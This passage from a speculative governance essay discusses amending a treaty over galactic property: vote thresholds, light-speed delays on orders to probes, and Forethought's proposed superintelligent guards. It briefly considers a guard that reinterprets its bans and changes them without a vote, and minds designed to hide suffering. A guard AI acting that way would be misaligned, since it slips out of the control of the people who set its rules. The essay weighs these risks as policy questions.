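If owners can amend the treaty by vote, the balance between allowing revision and reassuring owners depends on how many votes an amendment needs. Suppose each owner has one share and one vote, and a bloc just large enough to win takes all the losers' galaxies and divides them equally among its members.

| Votes needed | Extra galaxies for each member of the winning bloc | Owners needed to block a correction |
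|---|---|---|
| 51% | 96% | just over 49% |
| Two-thirds | 50% | just over a third |
| 90% | 11% | just over 10% |
| All | none | one |

A 51% rule lets members of the winning bloc nearly double their holdings, so everyone has an urgent reason to be in it. Under a 90% rule, a winning bloc would gain little by taking other people's galaxies, but a small movement can block any correction it dislikes. The movement in the earlier example, which began with 1% of the population and doubled every 25 years, would be large enough to do this within a century.

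The treaty could set a high threshold for taking galaxies away and a lower one for rules about how owners treat the inhabitants. Its drafters would then have to prevent people from using the easier procedure to get around the harder one. For example, a simple majority might let an unpopular owner keep her galaxy but pass a rule forbidding every use she has for it.

### Orders sent after launch

An amendment also has to reach the galaxy it concerns. Suppose that a probe leaves Earth at speed *v* and an order follows *T* years later at the speed of light, *c*. After *t* years the probe has covered a distance of *vt* and the order has covered *c*(*t* − *T*). The order catches the probe when the two distances are equal, which happens

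*t* = *T*/(1 − *v*/*c*)

years after the probe's launch, ignoring the expansion of space. If people on Earth change their minds after 100 years, the order catches a probe travelling at 99% of light speed 10,000 years after launch. At 99.9999% of light speed, it takes 100 million years.

A probe travelling that fast to a galaxy less than about 100 million light-years away would land before the order caught up with it. An order can reach a galaxy *D* light-years away before the probe does only if it is sent within *D*(*c*/*v* − 1) years of the launch.

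| Probe's speed, as a share of light speed | When an order sent 100 years after launch catches the probe | Latest order to reach Andromeda first | Latest order to reach a galaxy a billion light-years away first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 500 years | 625,000 years | 250 million years |
| 99% | 10,000 years | 25,000 years | 10 million years |
| 99.99% | 1 million years | 250 years | 100,000 years |
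| 99.9999% | 100 million years | 2.5 years | 1,000 years |

The times in the table are measured from the probe's launch. In the bottom row, an order sent to Andromeda a century after launch arrives about 97 years after the probe. If the guess is right that outcomes at each star stay open for only a few decades, the settlers could already defend themselves by then. Racing leaves later generations the least time to change the instructions, so a speed limit on probes would make revision easier as well as save fuel.

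Some galaxies will eventually be permanently out of reach of new orders from Earth, because the expansion of space moves the edge of the reachable universe, now 16.5 billion light-years away, inward by about one light-year a year. Probes travelling at 99% of light speed can reach galaxies up to 99% of the way to that edge. The last order that could reach the farthest of these would have to leave Earth within about 165 million years. For probes at 99.9999% of light speed, that limit is about 16,500 years.

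A traveller can still send a signal home from within half the reachable radius, but colonists who want to vote and learn the result must settle within a third of it, because the probe must go out, the vote must come back and the result must go out again. That leaves a twenty-seventh of the volume, or about 740 million of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, even if the probes travel at nearly the speed of light. People near Earth could therefore send orders to many galaxies whose inhabitants could never vote on them.

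Forethought repeats Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, roughly the time ships took to sail from England to Australia. A message sent at light speed would take more than four years to reach the star nearest the Sun.

The means of revision therefore have to be on board before launch. This is possible for expiry dates and conditions on use, because a guard on the probe can count the years or check the conditions without hearing from Earth. But somebody still has to decide what happens when a lease expires a billion light-years away. Jefferson's principle would give the decision to the people living there. If the owner designed them to agree with her, they will vote to carry on as before. The treaty could require every probe to bring settlers with a wide range of views, but it would have to do so before launch.

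Delay also does less harm when an order lifts a restriction than when it imposes one. Settlers lose time if permission arrives late, but if a ban takes an extra million years to reach them, they may have been doing the forbidden thing throughout. This is an argument for strict limits at launch that later votes can loosen, at least for the most distant galaxies.

### Changing the guards' rules

The question of revision matters most for Forethought's proposal to put a superintelligent guard on every probe, because each guard could overcome any resistance in its colony. Forethought calls the scheme "a lock-in event" and wants people to settle the final version of the code, if there is one, only after careful reflection, which might mean delaying the launches. The guards could not be sent later, because settlers who left without one might outrun or overpower it.

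Legitimate authorities could update the guards' rules. If everyone voted for a new prohibition, the guards in every star system would start to enforce it. If someone discovered a new way to destroy the universe, every guard would learn what to look for. Forethought doubts that such warnings will be necessary, since scientists will probably have worked out which of these disasters are possible before anyone leaves the solar system. It leaves open who should vote and how.

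According to Forethought, a code that covers too much and is too hard to change may shut off moral and social progress, while one that covers too little, or is too easy to change, will let people who want to do harm find loopholes or rewrite it.

A code that is both narrow and too hard to change may be the worst kind for possible victims, because nobody could extend it to those its drafters overlooked. Making rules hard to change therefore doesn't always make them safer, even if the only aim is to prevent harm.

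Updates also create a target for attack. Anyone who could forge or control them would have power over every settled star system, so the contest for control of revision would be fiercest over updates. As a safeguard, guards could wait 1,000 years before applying an update. People who regretted a vote could then send a retraction within 1,000 years, and it would arrive before the change took effect. The wait would have to be longer for the farthest galaxies, because the expansion of space stretches the gap between two messages. Urgent warnings would need an exemption, which an attacker would try to exploit.

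The guards could also expire. Forethought suggests that they might switch themselves off once people have settled every reachable star and the galaxies have drifted too far apart for a disaster in one to spread to another. If most lives come later, only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance. But Forethought acknowledges that guards that had switched off could not prevent suffering within their galaxies. It therefore makes sense for rules that protect neighbours from one another to expire, but not rules that protect inhabitants from their own rulers.

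### A short list of prohibitions

Forethought's guards would enforce bans everywhere on violating property rights, destroying the universe and creating suffering on an astronomical scale. The essay suggests that this may be close to the least lock-in that can avoid catastrophe. The last two bans don't depend on who owns what, but enforcing property rights also means enforcing whatever division the signatories made, however badly they made it.

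A treaty could fix those two bans, add a rule that arriving first gives no one title, and leave everything else open, including who owns the galaxies. If the guards enforced the rule about arrival, it would remove much of the incentive to race, as Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty does. But the parties would then have to trust a later process to give them a fair share. Two rivals with linear returns would need to be almost certain of getting that share, as they would under a moratorium.

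People who disagree about the best use of a galaxy may still agree on things that nobody should do in one. Few would defend forcing someone to live for ever, or designing minds to lie about whether they are suffering. A ban on designing such minds would also help later moral inquiry, because people will struggle to find out whether digital minds suffer if their makers have trained them to hide it. A ban on telling a colony's AI to ignore outside advice would let moral arguments reach the colony for as long as messages can arrive. Some religious communities would object, because they want a galaxy partly to avoid outside influence.

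Somebody has to interpret even a short list. Article 79 of the German constitution forbids any amendment that touches the principles of human dignity and democracy, but it lets two-thirds majorities in both chambers change most of the rest, and they have done so more than sixty times since 1949. The protected principles are brief and general, and judges decide what they require, so their application can change without any change in wording.

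A guard that applied such words as its makers understood them would preserve their mistakes. If it developed its own understanding, it could change the list without a vote. One compromise would let a guard extend a ban to kinds of victim its makers had overlooked, but never narrow it. An owner might then have to treat more beings well than she had expected when she signed. She would also have to trust that the guard wouldn't widen its definition of a victim until the bans ruled out everything she wanted to do.
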